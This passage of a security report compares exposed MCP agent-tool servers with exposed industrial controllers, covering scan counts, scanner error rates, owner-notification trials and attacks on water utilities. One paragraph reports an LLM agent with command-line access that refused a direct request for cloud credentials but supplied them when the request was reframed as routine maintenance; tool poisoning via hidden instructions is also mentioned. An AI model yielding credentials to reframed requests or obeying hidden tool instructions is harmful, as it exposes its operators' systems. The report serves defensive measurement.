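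A tool's name is also weak evidence of what the tool exposes, and Censys did not run any of the tools. One server, found on 18 hosts, looked like a company's production system and seemed to contain API keys, but Censys judged that it was probably a honeypot or an invented test. Cruz demonstrates the same problem with DBHub, a database server that serves a sample database of employees, departments and salaries when started in demonstration mode. Censys counted 52 DBHub servers, and a scan of tool names cannot distinguish those that hold real payroll data from those that hold the sample.

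Zhou and colleagues' finding that most open servers were tests or demonstrations therefore fits Censys's list better than it first appears to. They do not say how many servers they inspected, so a leak rate can't be calculated from the one leaked customer database.

Wiz went further than the other companies and called some of the tools that read data. About 10% of the exposed servers in its study gave access to a sensitive system, which is roughly one in seven of the servers that listed their tools to anyone. One returned a named person's retirement-account balance. Another gave access to an internal issue tracker that held security cases and passwords. Usually, the server logged in to its operator's systems with a stored credential and passed the results to whoever asked. Wiz did not try the tools that write or delete data, which included one for sending text messages and emails to a group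 of people, so it could not confirm that they worked.

If one in seven of the 3,233 open servers that Zhou and colleagues found had something sensitive behind them, that would be about 460 servers. This is a guess, and probably a high one, because Wiz studied organisations' cloud environments, while Zhou and colleagues' search also included hobby projects. Even so, 460 such servers would be a serious problem. Cruz found a server whose tools could delete programs, or run commands inside them, on a cluster managed with Kubernetes, software many companies use to run applications across groups of machines.

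Wiz also describes a type of server with no counterpart among industrial controllers, which puts a language-model agent with command-line access behind a single tool. The only check on a request is the model's decision whether to comply. One such agent refused a direct request for cloud credentials but supplied them when the researchers described the same action as routine maintenance.

Padilla reports 687 "tool instances" for running shell commands across the 640 confirmed servers. Censys also counted 687 system-control services, although the two totals describe different things in datasets of very different size. The match may be a coincidence, but it should not count as independent confirmation until someone checks it against the raw data.

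### Where the servers run, and how long they stay

Unlike exposed industrial controllers, MCP servers are mostly in the cloud. Two Amazon networks hosted 2,801 of the services Censys found (22.4%). Those two and the next six largest, which belonged to Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Tencent and the low-cost hosts Hetzner and DigitalOcean, hosted 41%. Among services that answered at a bare IP address, 40% were in the United States, 12% in China and 9% in Germany.

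Many of the servers in Padilla's scans seem to be short-lived. Of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) did not answer properly on 24 July. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers start servers for a test or a single session and then discard them. By contrast, most of the controllers that Dodson and colleagues tracked stayed at one address for years.

The counts from the four runs make that reading doubtful. If 193 servers had vanished and the population was stable or growing, about as many new ones should have replaced them. The run on 24 July found only 25 servers that had not appeared on 21 July, even though its list of candidates was longer.

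The count rose in the interval before that. Padilla confirmed 72, 140, 464 and 296 servers in the four runs, for a total of 640 different servers. The last two runs found 489 of these, so 151 appeared only in the first two. The first two runs confirmed at most 212 different servers, so at least 71% of the servers confirmed on 15 and 18 July were missing from both later runs, and at least 403 of the 464 confirmed on 21 July were new to the study. Thousands of developers acting separately would not plausibly produce more than 400 arrivals in one three-day interval and 25 in the next.

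A change in how well the probes worked would explain it more easily. Padilla could confirm 4.0% of candidates on 18 July, 11.8% on 21 July and 7.2% on 24 July. The scanner gave up on a connection after ten seconds and, as a courtesy, opened no more than three at once on the platforms that host many small servers. That limit could cause failures when a platform is slow. Padilla's reasons for churn include developers' laptops going offline and hosted applications restarting, and servers of both kinds come back. Padilla could not measure how many did, because 24 July was the last run.

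Some of the missing servers must really have gone offline. Knostic found many of its servers unstable, and Zhou and colleagues could not connect to or properly run 207 of the 1,118 servers they examined closely (18.5%), though that figure includes servers that were up but faulty. The 41.6% is best read as an upper limit on three-day turnover. Measuring turnover would require trying each missing server several times, from more than one network, before counting it as gone.

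Of the 41 servers that Padilla rated most dangerous, chiefly those that offered command execution without a login, nine (22%) were missing on 24 July, compared with 184 of the other 423 (43%). A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Padilla suggests that the dangerous servers stay up because they support real work. They may also tend to run on always-on rented machines, which answer a probe more reliably than applications on free platforms.

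### The wider growth in exposed AI services

MCP servers are a small part of the AI software exposed to the internet. Censys also tracks 43 AI tools, and the number of addresses exposing at least one of them rose from about 183,000 in October 2025 to over 294,000 in about July 2026. Censys put the increase at 63% in its full report, a rate that would nearly double the total in a year. Its count of industrial hosts has changed little since 2024 and is now less than half the number of addresses exposing AI tools.

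Exposure grew fastest for software that has already had serious flaws. The number of exposed copies of Langflow, a program for building AI workflows, grew by 169%. Several of its vulnerabilities let an attacker run code on the machine without logging in. Exposed copies of LiteLLM, which companies put between their own software and several AI providers, nearly doubled in number. An attacker who breaks into LiteLLM can get the keys for every provider it connects to.

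Both AI counts come from Censys, but changes in what it could recognise may have inflated the rise. Censys had no MCP probe in October 2025. If MCP servers are among the 43 tools, the 21,000 MCP services it found by early May could account for up to a fifth of the increase.

Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that researchers at the company Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, of which only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate. That test checks for a login at the level of the web connection and could miss a login page that a product shows after the connection opens, so the other 98% were not necessarily open.

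### Automated risk ratings

Several companies and researchers offer programs that read a server's code or tool descriptions and flag likely flaws. Their ratings supply many of the most alarming figures about MCP. Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, built MCPZoo, a collection of 64,611 distinct MCP servers, to test these programs. They used a team of AI agents to turn public source code into running software, and succeeded for more than 37,000 of the servers. The first release, described seven months earlier in *MCPZoo* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), had little more than ten thousand running servers. These are copies running in a laboratory, so the collection cannot show how many servers are exposed to the internet.

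Existing scanners flagged 96.89% of the servers as risky. When Chen and colleagues checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct, and the scanners gave conflicting results for the same servers. The share rated risky also depends on the threshold a scanner's author sets. Schipper (2026), in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, scanned 74,101 servers and placed 63% in the scanner's lowest-risk band.

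Using a language model as the reviewer does not remove the problem. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* used an AI agent to flag 17,558 vulnerabilities in MCP servers on GitHub, and a second agent running the same model cut these to just over 15,000. An agent running a different model then reviewed a random 2,287 of those and upheld only 438, or 19%. At that rate, fewer than 3,000 of the 15,000 would remain before any human review.

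Scanners also miss real threats. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested two open-source scanners on 120 malicious servers generated for the study, ten for each of twelve kinds of attack. One scanner detected four of the servers. A clean result therefore does not mean that a server is safe, even if the scanner raises many false alarms.

A scanner whose error rate is known can still be useful. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) reports a scan of the code of 14,353 servers, which flagged nearly one in ten for settings that would expose a server to the network, such as listening on every connection or disabling authentication. A check found 71% of the alerts correct, which lowers the estimate to 6.83%. The estimate is for code that could produce an exposed server, and many installed copies will only ever run on a laptop.

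That paper also casts doubt on part of Padilla's results. Its scan found no tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions to the AI model inside a tool's description. Padilla reports tool poisoning on 47 of 414 live servers (11%). Live servers may differ from published code, and Padilla's category is broader, since it also includes tools whose definitions change during a session. But these counts come from automated tests, and Padilla writes that nobody has yet measured how often each test is right. The 68 vulnerabilities Padilla confirmed by hand are much stronger evidence.

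## Trials of telling owners that they are exposed

Many owners of equipment found in a scan may not know that it responds to anyone on the internet, and warning them takes little effort. Several teams have tested whether such warnings help. They warned some owners and waited until the trial ended to warn the rest. One of these trials covered industrial controllers. The evidence for agent tools is weaker because the researchers who reported flaws in them warned everyone affected, which left no comparison group.

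### Emails about 45,770 controllers

In *You've Got Vulnerability*, Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) report the central experiment, which they ran early that year. Using the same scans as Mirian and colleagues, they listed 45,770 industrial hosts that answered on all three days from 22 to 24 January, which excluded devices whose addresses changed from day to day. For each host they looked up the abuse contact, an email address for reports of misuse that a network's operator publishes in WHOIS, the public register of internet addresses. About 80% of the hosts had one. This gave them 2,563 contacts, with an average of 14 hosts each.

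The team assigned these contacts to groups at random:

| Who received the warning | Contacts |
|---|---|
| Nobody (control group) | 657 |
| The contact, in a short email | 413 |
| The contact, in a short email with a link to a web page | 413 |
| The contact, in a long email | 413 |
| The national response team of the host's country | 174 |
| US-CERT, with a request to pass the warning on | 493 |

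The short email said in a few lines that an internet-wide scan had found the devices and explained why that was dangerous. The long one also covered how the scan worked, details of the weakness and possible remedies. National response teams, often called CERTs, coordinate how a country handles security problems, and US-CERT was the American one. All the messages came from an address at the University of California, Berkeley, and included a file listing the affected hosts.

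The team then scanned the same hosts every day. It counted a host as fixed if at least one of its industrial protocols stopped answering and did not answer in later scans. It counted a contact as having "remediated" if at least one of the contact's hosts was fixed. This definition is generous because an operator with 50 exposed controllers could meet it by disconnecting one.

Two days after the warnings, 6.8% of the contacts who got the long email had taken some action, compared with 1.7% of those whose national team had the list and 1.0% of those left to US-CERT. After two weeks, the rate for the long email was three times the control group's. The researchers chose their statistical test after running the experiment and acknowledged that this could bias the result. But under that test, the probability of so large a gap arising by chance was below one in 10,000, so a different test would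 probably also find a significant difference.

The length of the email mattered less than who received it. The long version was about 55% more effective than the short ones after two days, but the gap then narrowed and was not statistically significant. Notifying operators indirectly, through national teams or US-CERT, worked much worse. Some national teams evidently warned operators, and others seem to have ignored the list. The group assigned to US-CERT did no better than the control group. Li and colleagues suspected that US-CERT had passed nothing on, and one national team that should have heard from US-CERT confirmed that it had not.

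Most of the contacts who acted did so within days, although some controllers were still being disconnected up to the tenth day. A month after the first warning, the team sent a second email to half of a group of 300 contacts who had received the long email and done nothing. That half did no better than the other half. Li and colleagues concluded that these contacts were probably the wrong people to ask, or unable or unwilling to make the fix, rather than just forgetful.

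The same study tested warnings about two other problems. The first was servers and routers that blocked outsiders at their ordinary IPv4 address but let them in through IPv6, the newer form of internet address. For this problem, the long email raised the rate to 2.4 times the baseline. The second was amplifiers, badly configured servers that answer a small request with a much larger reply. Attackers use them to flood a victim with traffic by sending requests that seem to come from the victim. No form of warning had a significant effect on amplifier operators.

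Those operators had already heard a great deal about amplifiers, including from several earlier notification campaigns, and attackers were already using their machines. Any operator willing to act on a warning had probably done so before the trial. It is therefore risky to apply the 2016 result to controllers that are exposed today. After ten more years of warnings, the owners who remain exposed may be more like the amplifier operators than the controller owners of 2016.

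### Why a silent device is not necessarily a fixed one

Some contacts in the control group also counted as having acted, although nobody had written to them. Li and colleagues estimated that the long email raised the rate by 11 percentage points over the control group. If that increase also tripled the rate for controllers, about 5.5% of the unwarned contacts and 16.5% of the warned ones counted as having acted. Without a control group, the team would have credited its emails with the full 16.5 points instead of 11.

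A host can go silent because its owner has put it behind a firewall, but also because it has lost power or its address has changed. The researchers tried to tell these apart by looking for refusals, which an online machine often sends when a port is closed but an offline machine cannot send. But firewalls often drop unwanted requests without replying. Fewer than 20% of hosts sent refusals, and the share was almost the same in the warned and unwarned groups, so the refusals did not show why hosts had gone silent.

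Under the generous definition, one silent host is enough to count a contact as having acted, so churn looks even more like repair. If each host independently has a 1% chance of going silent for good during the trial, a contact with one host has a 1% chance of being counted as having acted, but a contact with 100 hosts has a 63% chance. A large internet provider could easily be counted as having remediated without anyone opening the email. Random assignment deals with this because both groups should contain a similar mix of large and small contacts.

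Owners may also fix the problem for reasons unrelated to the warning. *I believe it’s incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam* (Hennig, Veit and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier trial in which Zeng and colleagues warned website owners that browsers would soon stop trusting their security certificates. After 40 days, about 90% of the warned owners had fixed the problem, but the unwarned owners had done about as well. The issue was already so prominent that the emails made no noticeable difference.

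Churn would be a bigger problem in a campaign to notify owners of exposed agent tools. Of the 464 MCP servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July 2026, 193 were missing three days later. If Padilla had emailed the owners of all 464 on the first day, 42% of the servers would have appeared fixed at the next scan, even if no owner had read the email.

### What the gain amounts to

Across all three problems, no message got more than 18% of contacts to take action that a scanner could detect within two weeks.

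If all 2,563 contacts for industrial devices had received the long email, an 11-point gain would have meant about 280 more of them taking some action (0.11 × 2,563 = 282). In the trial, 413 contacts received it, and about 45 more took action as a result.

The effect on the number of exposed devices is harder to estimate, because only about 40% of the operators who fixed one host fixed all of theirs. If each of the 280 contacts had disconnected a single device, the total would have fallen by 0.6%. If each had an average number of hosts and disconnected all of them, it would have fallen by about 4,000, or 9%. The actual reduction lies between these figures, probably closer to the lower one. Mirian and colleagues' counts rose by about 2,300 hosts over the same winter, so newly connected devices could have offset much of the reduction even if the campaign succeeded.

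Even so, getting 280 operators to act is worth sending a few thousand emails. The recipients didn't seem to mind. Of the 22 who replied about industrial devices, 17 were positive and five were neutral, and 12 of the 22 said they were taking action.

### Where warnings get lost

Later trials on websites and servers help explain why most recipients do nothing. *Make notifications great again*, a study of several warning campaigns about a vulnerable setting in nameservers (the machines that translate domain names into addresses), lists many ways a warning can fail. The sender may be unable to identify the right recipient, and the recipient may distrust, overlook, ignore or misunderstand the message.

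Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues (2018), in *Didn't You Hear Me?*, followed warnings through some of these stages. In early 2017 they studied more than 24,000 websites that either had left a code repository open to the public, which can reveal passwords, or ran a version of the publishing software WordPress with known flaws. The team warned six groups with different styles of email and left a seventh unwarned. One style contained an image that loaded from the team's server, so the researchers could tell when a recipient opened the email. The email linked to a detailed report.

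| | Open code repository | Outdated WordPress |
|---|---|---|
| Unwarned sites fixed after six weeks | 13.0% | 14.2% |
| Warned sites fixed after six weeks | 24.1% | 16.5% |
| Sites in the image group | 1,548 | 2,370 |
| Opened the email | 490 | 642 |
| Opened the email and the report | 129 | 96 |
| Opened both and fixed the problem | 96 | 32 |

The gain for open repositories was again 11 points. About three quarters of the owners who opened both the email and the report fixed the problem, but only 8% of the group opened both. People who follow a link in an unexpected email are probably more conscientious than most, so this result doesn't show that three quarters of all owners would act if they read the report.

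Most WordPress site owners who read the warning still did not fix the problem. Those who fixed it had last updated their sites an average of 60 days earlier, compared with 115 days for those who did not, so many of the remaining sites were probably half abandoned. WordPress also installs many updates automatically, so the sites still vulnerable in 2017 had missed those updates.

For 13% of the sites with open repositories and 15% of the WordPress sites, every email bounced. In the first round, 85% of emails to "security@" addresses, which are meant for such warnings, bounced. Spam filters seem to have stopped many more. Among the messages delivered to owners of open repositories, recipients loaded the image in 10% of those sent to Google's mail servers, 45% of those sent to Microsoft's and 37% of the rest.

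Hennig and colleagues had much less trouble with delivery. They warned the owners of 581 German websites hacked to redirect visitors to fake shops, and collected each address by hand from the site's published contact details. Only two emails bounced. This method works for websites because they usually state who runs them. An exposed controller may reveal only its network address and perhaps its make and model.

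Hennig and colleagues tested whether a more authoritative sender would help. They sent warnings from a university, the German government's response team or the company hosting the site, and found no significant difference between the three. Nor did it matter whether the message was neutral, threatened that the host might block the site, or mentioned damage to its reputation. Eight weeks after the first email, 42% of the warned sites were clean. The warned sites recovered faster than 205 unwarned ones, but the comparison was not fully random because the team always warned schools, hospitals, doctors and lawyers.

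The researchers then phoned owners who had done nothing. Of the 42 who agreed to an interview, 14 did not recall reading the email and 11 had read it but took it for spam. One doubted that a federal office would check an unimportant website for free and decided "that can only be spam". In Stock and colleagues' trial, emails with a valid digital signature to prove the sender's identity did no better than unsigned ones. In Li and colleagues' trial, translated emails did worse than English ones, and some German and Dutch recipients were suspicious of an American university writing to them in their own language.

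Stock and colleagues sent a reminder after two weeks, and over the next two weeks the gain for open repositories grew from 7 to 11 points. A second reminder had no effect. Li and colleagues waited a month before sending their reminder, and it did not help, so a first reminder may only work soon after the original email.

*Behind the Curtain* (Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with people at 24 hosting companies and web agencies in eleven countries. All but three already knew about warnings of this kind, and most of the companies handled them routinely. If a customer's site was sending spam or hosting a phishing page, almost all of them would remove the harmful content and tell the customer. But they usually regarded a flaw that nobody had yet exploited as the customer's business, because customers pay little, compromises happen daily, and the contract often makes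 the customer responsible for the software.

An exposed controller is a flaw that may not yet have been exploited, so a company that thinks this way would at best forward the email. In Li and colleagues' trial, the five contacts who were sent the long email and were responsible for devices using DNP3 were all internet providers, and none of their DNP3 devices had been fixed after ten days. Five contacts are too few to prove anything, but one would expect providers to be unable to act. A remote power station might also need new hardware before its owner could take it off the internet.

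Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Tell Me You Fixed It*, studied a more forceful option, in which the network operator quarantines a vulnerable system until its owner fixes it. Hennig and colleagues cite quarantine among measures that can raise fix rates. It gives the owner an immediate reason to act, even if nobody reads a warning email. But a provider that cuts off a pumping station might leave the utility unable to see or control its pumps, so quarantine is much harder to justify for industrial equipment than for a home computer or a website.

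### When the address belongs to a mobile carrier

Finding the owner of a controller is probably harder now than any of these trials suggests. About 94,000 of the roughly 134,000 exposed industrial hosts are on consumer and mobile networks, where the address register usually lists the telecommunications carrier. Censys calls this an "exposure notification gap". The carrier neither runs the device nor has authority over its settings, and the utility or manufacturer that does run it may never hear about the problem.

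Li and colleagues' measure makes the gap look smaller than it is. They counted contacts, which was reasonable for a test of emails, but this gave each contact the same weight whether it had one exposed device or a thousand. If 70% of devices sit behind a limited number of carriers, a campaign could persuade many small companies to act and barely change the total number of exposed devices. Suppose that no carrier passes a warning on, and that warnings about the other 40,000 hosts achieve the full 11 points, with every operator who responds disconnecting everything. The total would fall by about 4,400, or 3%.

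Reaching the company may not be enough either. In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that operators, equipment vendors or contractors may have installed cellular modems without documenting them, and that routine scans of a company's own addresses may miss them. A water utility warned about an address it does not recognise could check its records, find nothing and conclude that the sender was mistaken.

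A carrier could still help by forwarding warnings, since it has to know who pays for each connection. The bill may be in the name of the contractor who fitted the modem, but the contractor can at least call the customer. Hennig and colleagues' trial gives some reason to think forwarding could work, because hosting companies that wrote to their own customers did as well as the university, which had to look up each address by hand. But those companies had agreed to take part, and Stivala and colleagues' interviews suggest that many would not make the extra effort.

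### What disclosure has done for agent tools

Researchers who find flaws in MCP servers have mostly told the software's developers rather than the people who run it. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) distinguishes disclosure, in which the finder of a new flaw tells those who can mitigate it, from notification, which concerns known flaws that remain in use and is difficult because it requires reliable contact details for a large number of owners. Disclosure can lead to a patch, but exposed copies stay vulnerable until someone installs it. When a server requires no login, there may be nothing to patch, because the software may already have a login that the owner never turned on.

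Padilla reported 68 flaws as security advisories on GitHub. Each advisory names the affected package and versions, and gives its maintainer at least 90 days before publication. When Padilla wrote up the results, 19 of the advisories were public and 49 were still under embargo. Padilla published an advisory once the maintainer had acknowledged it or the time had run out, so some of the 19 public flaws may not have been fixed.

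After being notified, the maintainer of a document-search server patched a flaw that let callers insert their own commands into its database queries. Another developer had a tool that would fetch any web address, including an internal one that can reveal a cloud account's credentials, and restricted it to a list of approved sites. Padilla describes the response as uneven. Some developers patched within 24 hours, others had not replied after weeks, and some had abandoned projects whose servers were still online. Most developers were individuals with no security contact or procedure for handling reports.

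Nine of the servers that Padilla rated most dangerous disappeared between the last two scans. The paper's introduction describes them as fixed or taken out of service, but according to its results section, a disappearance cannot confirm a repair. Since the less dangerous servers disappeared more often, the nine disappearances are not evidence that warnings worked.

Zhou and colleagues told the companies responsible about the login flaws they had confirmed. Several acknowledged the reports, and the study led to nine entries in the public CVE catalogue of security flaws. Seven concern login services that let anyone register a program and have users' authorisation codes sent to an address of their choice. Another concerns a server that would send those codes to an attacker's site. Only one concerns a server with no login, the customer database that its owner had opened by mistake. A CVE entry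 does not show that every affected server has been repaired.

These campaigns have led to some repairs, but they cannot show how many owners would have made repairs without a warning. Both teams reported every flaw they confirmed, which was responsible but left no unwarned group for comparison. Their reports were mainly about specific flaws in specific products. Zhou and colleagues left checks of other servers that list their tools to strangers for future work. Neither campaign therefore shows what would happen if someone emailed the owners of all 3,233 servers found open.

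A controlled trial would be feasible. If 42% of unwarned servers disappeared during the trial and warnings raised that to 53%, the standard formula for comparing two proportions gives about 320 owners in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, compared with about 120 for the controllers of 2016. Zhou and colleagues should have found enough open servers for this, even after allowing for duplicates. The researchers would have to randomly assign owners instead of servers, because one owner may run hundreds of copies.

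An MCP trial could also use a better measure of repair. Plain Modbus has no login to switch on, so a controller usually stops responding to scans once its owner has secured it, but controllers also stop responding for other reasons. An MCP server can stay online and start requiring credentials, which a scanner can detect. If researchers counted only servers that had added a login, churn would hardly affect the result, although they would miss owners who responded by shutting their servers down.

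The hardest part would be justifying the control group. Li and colleagues warned their control group when the study ended, but even a two-week delay is difficult to defend for a server that lets strangers run commands on a company's machine. Researchers could warn the owners of those servers at once and run the trial on less dangerous ones, much as Hennig and colleagues kept hospitals and schools out of their control group. The trial would then provide little evidence about the most dangerous servers.

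### Are cloud customers easier to reach?

Many exposed MCP servers run on rented cloud machines, so looking up a server's IP address will often lead to a company such as Amazon or Google, much as looking up a controller's leads to a mobile carrier. But there are usually more ways to find the owner. More than a third of the services that Censys found in April 2026 responded only to requests that included the right hostname, and a hostname often leads to a website with contact details. A server's name and tools may also identify the company or project behind it. The cloud company can write to the account holder and can usually suspend the machine.

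It is less clear whether cloud companies would use these advantages. Stivala and colleagues interviewed people at firms that rent out virtual private servers, which customers manage themselves. Many MCP servers run on similar machines. The firms said that their contracts did not oblige them to oversee customers' applications. One firm rented all its infrastructure and received complaints only through the company it rented from, so a warning would pass through two businesses before reaching the customer. Only three of the 24 companies in the study had more than 1,000 employees, and the largest cloud providers may have better procedures.

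Owners are probably easier to reach through a cloud host than through a mobile carrier, but that may not make them much more likely to act. In Hennig and colleagues' trial, the hosting companies knew their customers and wrote to them directly, but got no better results than the other senders. Hennig and colleagues also cite a trial in which messages through Google Search Console, a service for website owners, worked no better than email.

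Warnings about agent tools would also go to many people who left their servers open on purpose. In Li and colleagues' trial, none of the 22 people who replied about industrial devices disputed the warning, but 12 of the 48 who replied about IPv6 firewalls did, and half of those 12 said the setting was intentional. MCP servers are probably more like the IPv6 case, since many offer public data or demonstrations. If a cloud company forwarded thousands of warnings about weather tools, its customers would soon learn to ignore them. Senders would do better to check what each server offers and send warnings only about those whose tools could plausibly do harm.

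On the other hand, people who run MCP servers are more likely than most to understand a warning and be able to act on it. In that respect they resemble the owners of open code repositories, who responded much better than the WordPress users in Stock and colleagues' trial. The exceptions are the abandoned projects that Padilla found still online. Warnings sent to their owners may go unread, and the hosting company may be the only party able to shut them down. It would have to be willing to suspend a customer's server before anyone had abused it.

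## What attacks did to exposed systems, and to their number

Most owners who are warned leave their equipment online. They might act once attackers start shutting down pumps, and the number of exposed systems would then fall somewhat after the first serious losses. Researchers have tested this by setting up decoys to see how soon attackers arrive, and by counting particular makes of controller before and after real attacks.

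### Decoys that almost nobody attacked

By the early 2010s, the US Department of Homeland Security was warning that Shodan gave skilled attackers easy access to fragile equipment. In a thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, *Impact of the Shodan Computer Search Engine*, Bodenheim (2014) pointed out that nobody had evidence of attackers using it that way. Bodenheim put four decoys on the internet for 55 days, each made to look like an Allen-Bradley PLC from Rockwell Automation. Shodan listed all four within 19 days. Bodenheim expected traffic to rise after that, but it did not, and nobody launched an attack on the decoys that was aimed at industrial equipment. Changing the text that a decoy returned could keep it out of Shodan's search results, but did not stop anyone who already had its address.

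In August 2015, Mirian and colleagues monitored about a million unused internet addresses to see who was scanning for industrial systems. They recorded about 2,100 scans for industrial protocols, less than 1% of all scanning traffic. Ten organisations sent over 98% of the industrial traffic. Kudelski Security, Shodan and the University of Michigan, where several of the researchers worked, together sent about three quarters. Most of the rest came from a Chinese network and from hosting companies whose customers the team could not identify.

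The team also ran 20 decoy controllers on Amazon's cloud for ten weeks that winter. They received 5,252 connections, or between three and four per decoy per day. The visiting machines sent requests to identify the device, and the researchers found no command that would have changed its state. But about 8% of these machines belonged to "bulletproof" hosting companies, which tolerate customers that other hosts would expel. The researchers also suspected that an attacker would begin with the same harmless requests.

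Neither experiment could have detected rare attacks. Bodenheim's four decoys were online for a combined 220 days. If attackers struck the average controller once a year at random, there would be a 55% chance that none of the four saw an attack. The 20 later decoys were online for a combined total of nearly four years, which lowers that chance to about 2%. The larger experiment therefore suggests that an attack on any one controller was rarer than once a year, but it is compatible with one every ten years. Its decoys were also in a data centre, so a careful attacker might have recognised them as fake, because pumping stations are not normally found there.

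Mirian and colleagues thought controllers had little monetary value to criminals seeking botnet machines or financial passwords. Results from more recent decoys fit that explanation. In a 90-day study by the security company Forescout, reported in BetaNews' *Industrial routers on the front line of attacks*, industrial routers drew 67% of the malicious activity. Most of the requests were automated password guesses. A router is a small general-purpose computer with an internet connection, so it is useful to criminals who have no interest in the plant behind it.

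### Unitronics controllers in 2023

In November 2023 a group calling itself CyberAv3ngers began breaking into controllers made by the Israeli company Unitronics. They replaced the picture on each controller's screen with a message that they targeted equipment made in Israel. According to Forescout's *Better Safe Than Sorry*, the victims included the water authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, a brewery and a public aquarium. In Ireland an attack cut off a local water supply for two days.

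FBI, CISA and other agencies' *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) ties the group to Iran's Revolutionary Guard and counts at least 75 compromised devices. It also reports that the attackers had replaced the devices' control programs with malicious code, which investigators were still finding in 2026. Early on, the attackers appeared to have changed only the screens.

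American owners of Unitronics controllers had reason to expect the wave of attacks that reached Aliquippa. The first known attacks on Unitronics equipment in Israel, in February 2022, came 21 months earlier and used the same imagery, as did further attacks there in April 2023. In March 2023, eight months before the wave, a Telegram channel published a guide to finding and taking over these controllers. Forescout found that the number of exposed Unitronics controllers in Israel began to fall in early 2022, but the American number fell only at the end of 2023, after attacks on American victims.

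Forescout had counted over 1,800 exposed Unitronics controllers worldwide that November. The 75 known victims were about 4% of that number, although other victims may not have reported attacks. Forescout thinks the attackers worked by hand, since a simple script could have reached every controller that was open in the same way. If so, the other owners were spared mainly because the attackers did not spend time on them.

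Attackers also did not need to understand the equipment. Forescout describes another group that claimed to have attacked a controller used in electricity networks. The group's command was identical to the example in a public attack tool's documentation, and the group probably did not know what the command would do to that device.

### Water systems in 2026

In their advisory of 7 April 2026, the agencies reported that an Iranian-affiliated group had been disrupting PLCs at American water, energy and local government organisations since at least March. The attackers altered the controllers' programs and the data on operators' displays. Some changes disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without the operators knowing. The group had been using some of the internet addresses listed in the advisory since January 2025, so it may have been connecting to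 controllers for more than a year before the disruptions.

The advisory first covered Rockwell controllers, and on 22 July the agencies extended it to Schneider Electric and Siemens equipment. Five days later, attacks on water utilities began. *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a notice issued on 30 July by the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency, reports incidents in at least seven states. The attackers targeted two small Rockwell models, the MicroLogix 1100 and 1400. They changed the controllers' network addresses and passwords, and operators could no longer monitor or control their equipment. Some utilities had flooding, and some lost water pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes.

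On the same day, CISA (2026) warned that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. According to Forescout (2026), Minnesota reported attacks on more than 30 water systems, and those in the city of Plymouth affected two water towers and 14 sewage lift stations, all on cellular connections.

Accounts of the campaign's size differ. Forescout cites the FBI and EPA notice for a count of at least 12 states, but the notice gives seven. Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities* (2026) traces the 12 to an ABC News report. In late August, SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reported the first federal count, of more than 100 exposed water systems targeted in July. Most were PLCs connected directly to a cellular modem.

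It is also unclear who was responsible. The FBI and EPA did not name anyone in their notice. Jones (2026), in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*, reported on 20 August that suspicion had fallen on Iran-linked groups, while Forescout found no confirmed link between the water attacks and the campaign described in the April advisory.

Nobody has published how long the affected controllers had been online. Cheek (2026) could not establish when any of the exposed Rockwell devices first appeared online in *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*, an analysis for the security company Flare. But most of the controllers Dodson and colleagues tracked stayed at one address for years, and some of the MicroLogix controllers must be fairly old, because Rockwell stopped selling the MicroLogix 1100 in April 2022. So many of the victims had probably been exposed for years without visible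 harm.

The danger then arrived within days. Cheek cites a Censys count of 2,945 exposed Rockwell hosts in the United States on 30 July. If the 100 or so water systems targeted that month were all among them, attackers reached roughly one host in 30. The share among water utilities would be higher, since many of the hosts belong to other kinds of owner. Average yearly risk is a poor guide for any one owner, because a controller can go untouched for years until a group takes an interest in its make or country.

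### Did the attacks lead owners to disconnect?

The best evidence that attacks reduced the number of exposed systems comes from Unitronics controllers. The number exposed fell from over 1,800 in November 2023 to 937 in early February 2024, a drop of almost 48%. The count had already been falling, so the attacks did not cause the whole drop, but Forescout's data shows that it fell clearly faster after them. The counts in Israel and the United States also each began to fall around the time of the attacks there.

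Warnings alone seem to have worked more slowly. In early 2023 Forescout told CISA about exposed controllers from Schneider Electric and Wago, two other makers whose products had not faced a mass attack. A year later about half were unchanged, about 30% had gone offline, and another 20% were still online but had closed the industrial port. Forescout had no unwarned group for comparison.

After the first few months the pattern becomes less clear. Censys' *ICS & Iran, Part 2* (2026) follows four product families that Iranian groups had attacked or shown interest in:

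| Equipment | June 2025 | March 2026 | Change | Earlier Iranian activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitronics controllers | 1,697 | 1,649 | −2.8% | Attacks in 2023 |
| Orpak fuel-station software | 123 | 85 | −30.9% | Attacks claimed in 2023 |
| Red Lion panels and controllers | 2,639 | 2,303 | −12.7% | Among vendors reportedly affected by malware described in 2024 |
| Tridium Niagara building systems | 43,167 | 40,200 | −6.9% | Online queries about default passwords, no known attacks |

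If attacks were the main reason for the declines, the number of exposed Unitronics systems should have fallen more than the number of Niagara systems, but it fell less than half as much. The most exposed Unitronics owners may already have disconnected in 2023, leaving those who are harder to persuade. The Niagara figure is also unreliable, because the count rose to more than 62,000 in September 2025 and then fell back, for reasons Censys could not explain. That swing was about six times as large as the decline in the table.

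The large Orpak percentage amounts to only 38 systems. Turkey accounted for 15 of them, and its drop closely matched a drop on one mobile operator's network. One company replacing its equipment could have caused most of that change.

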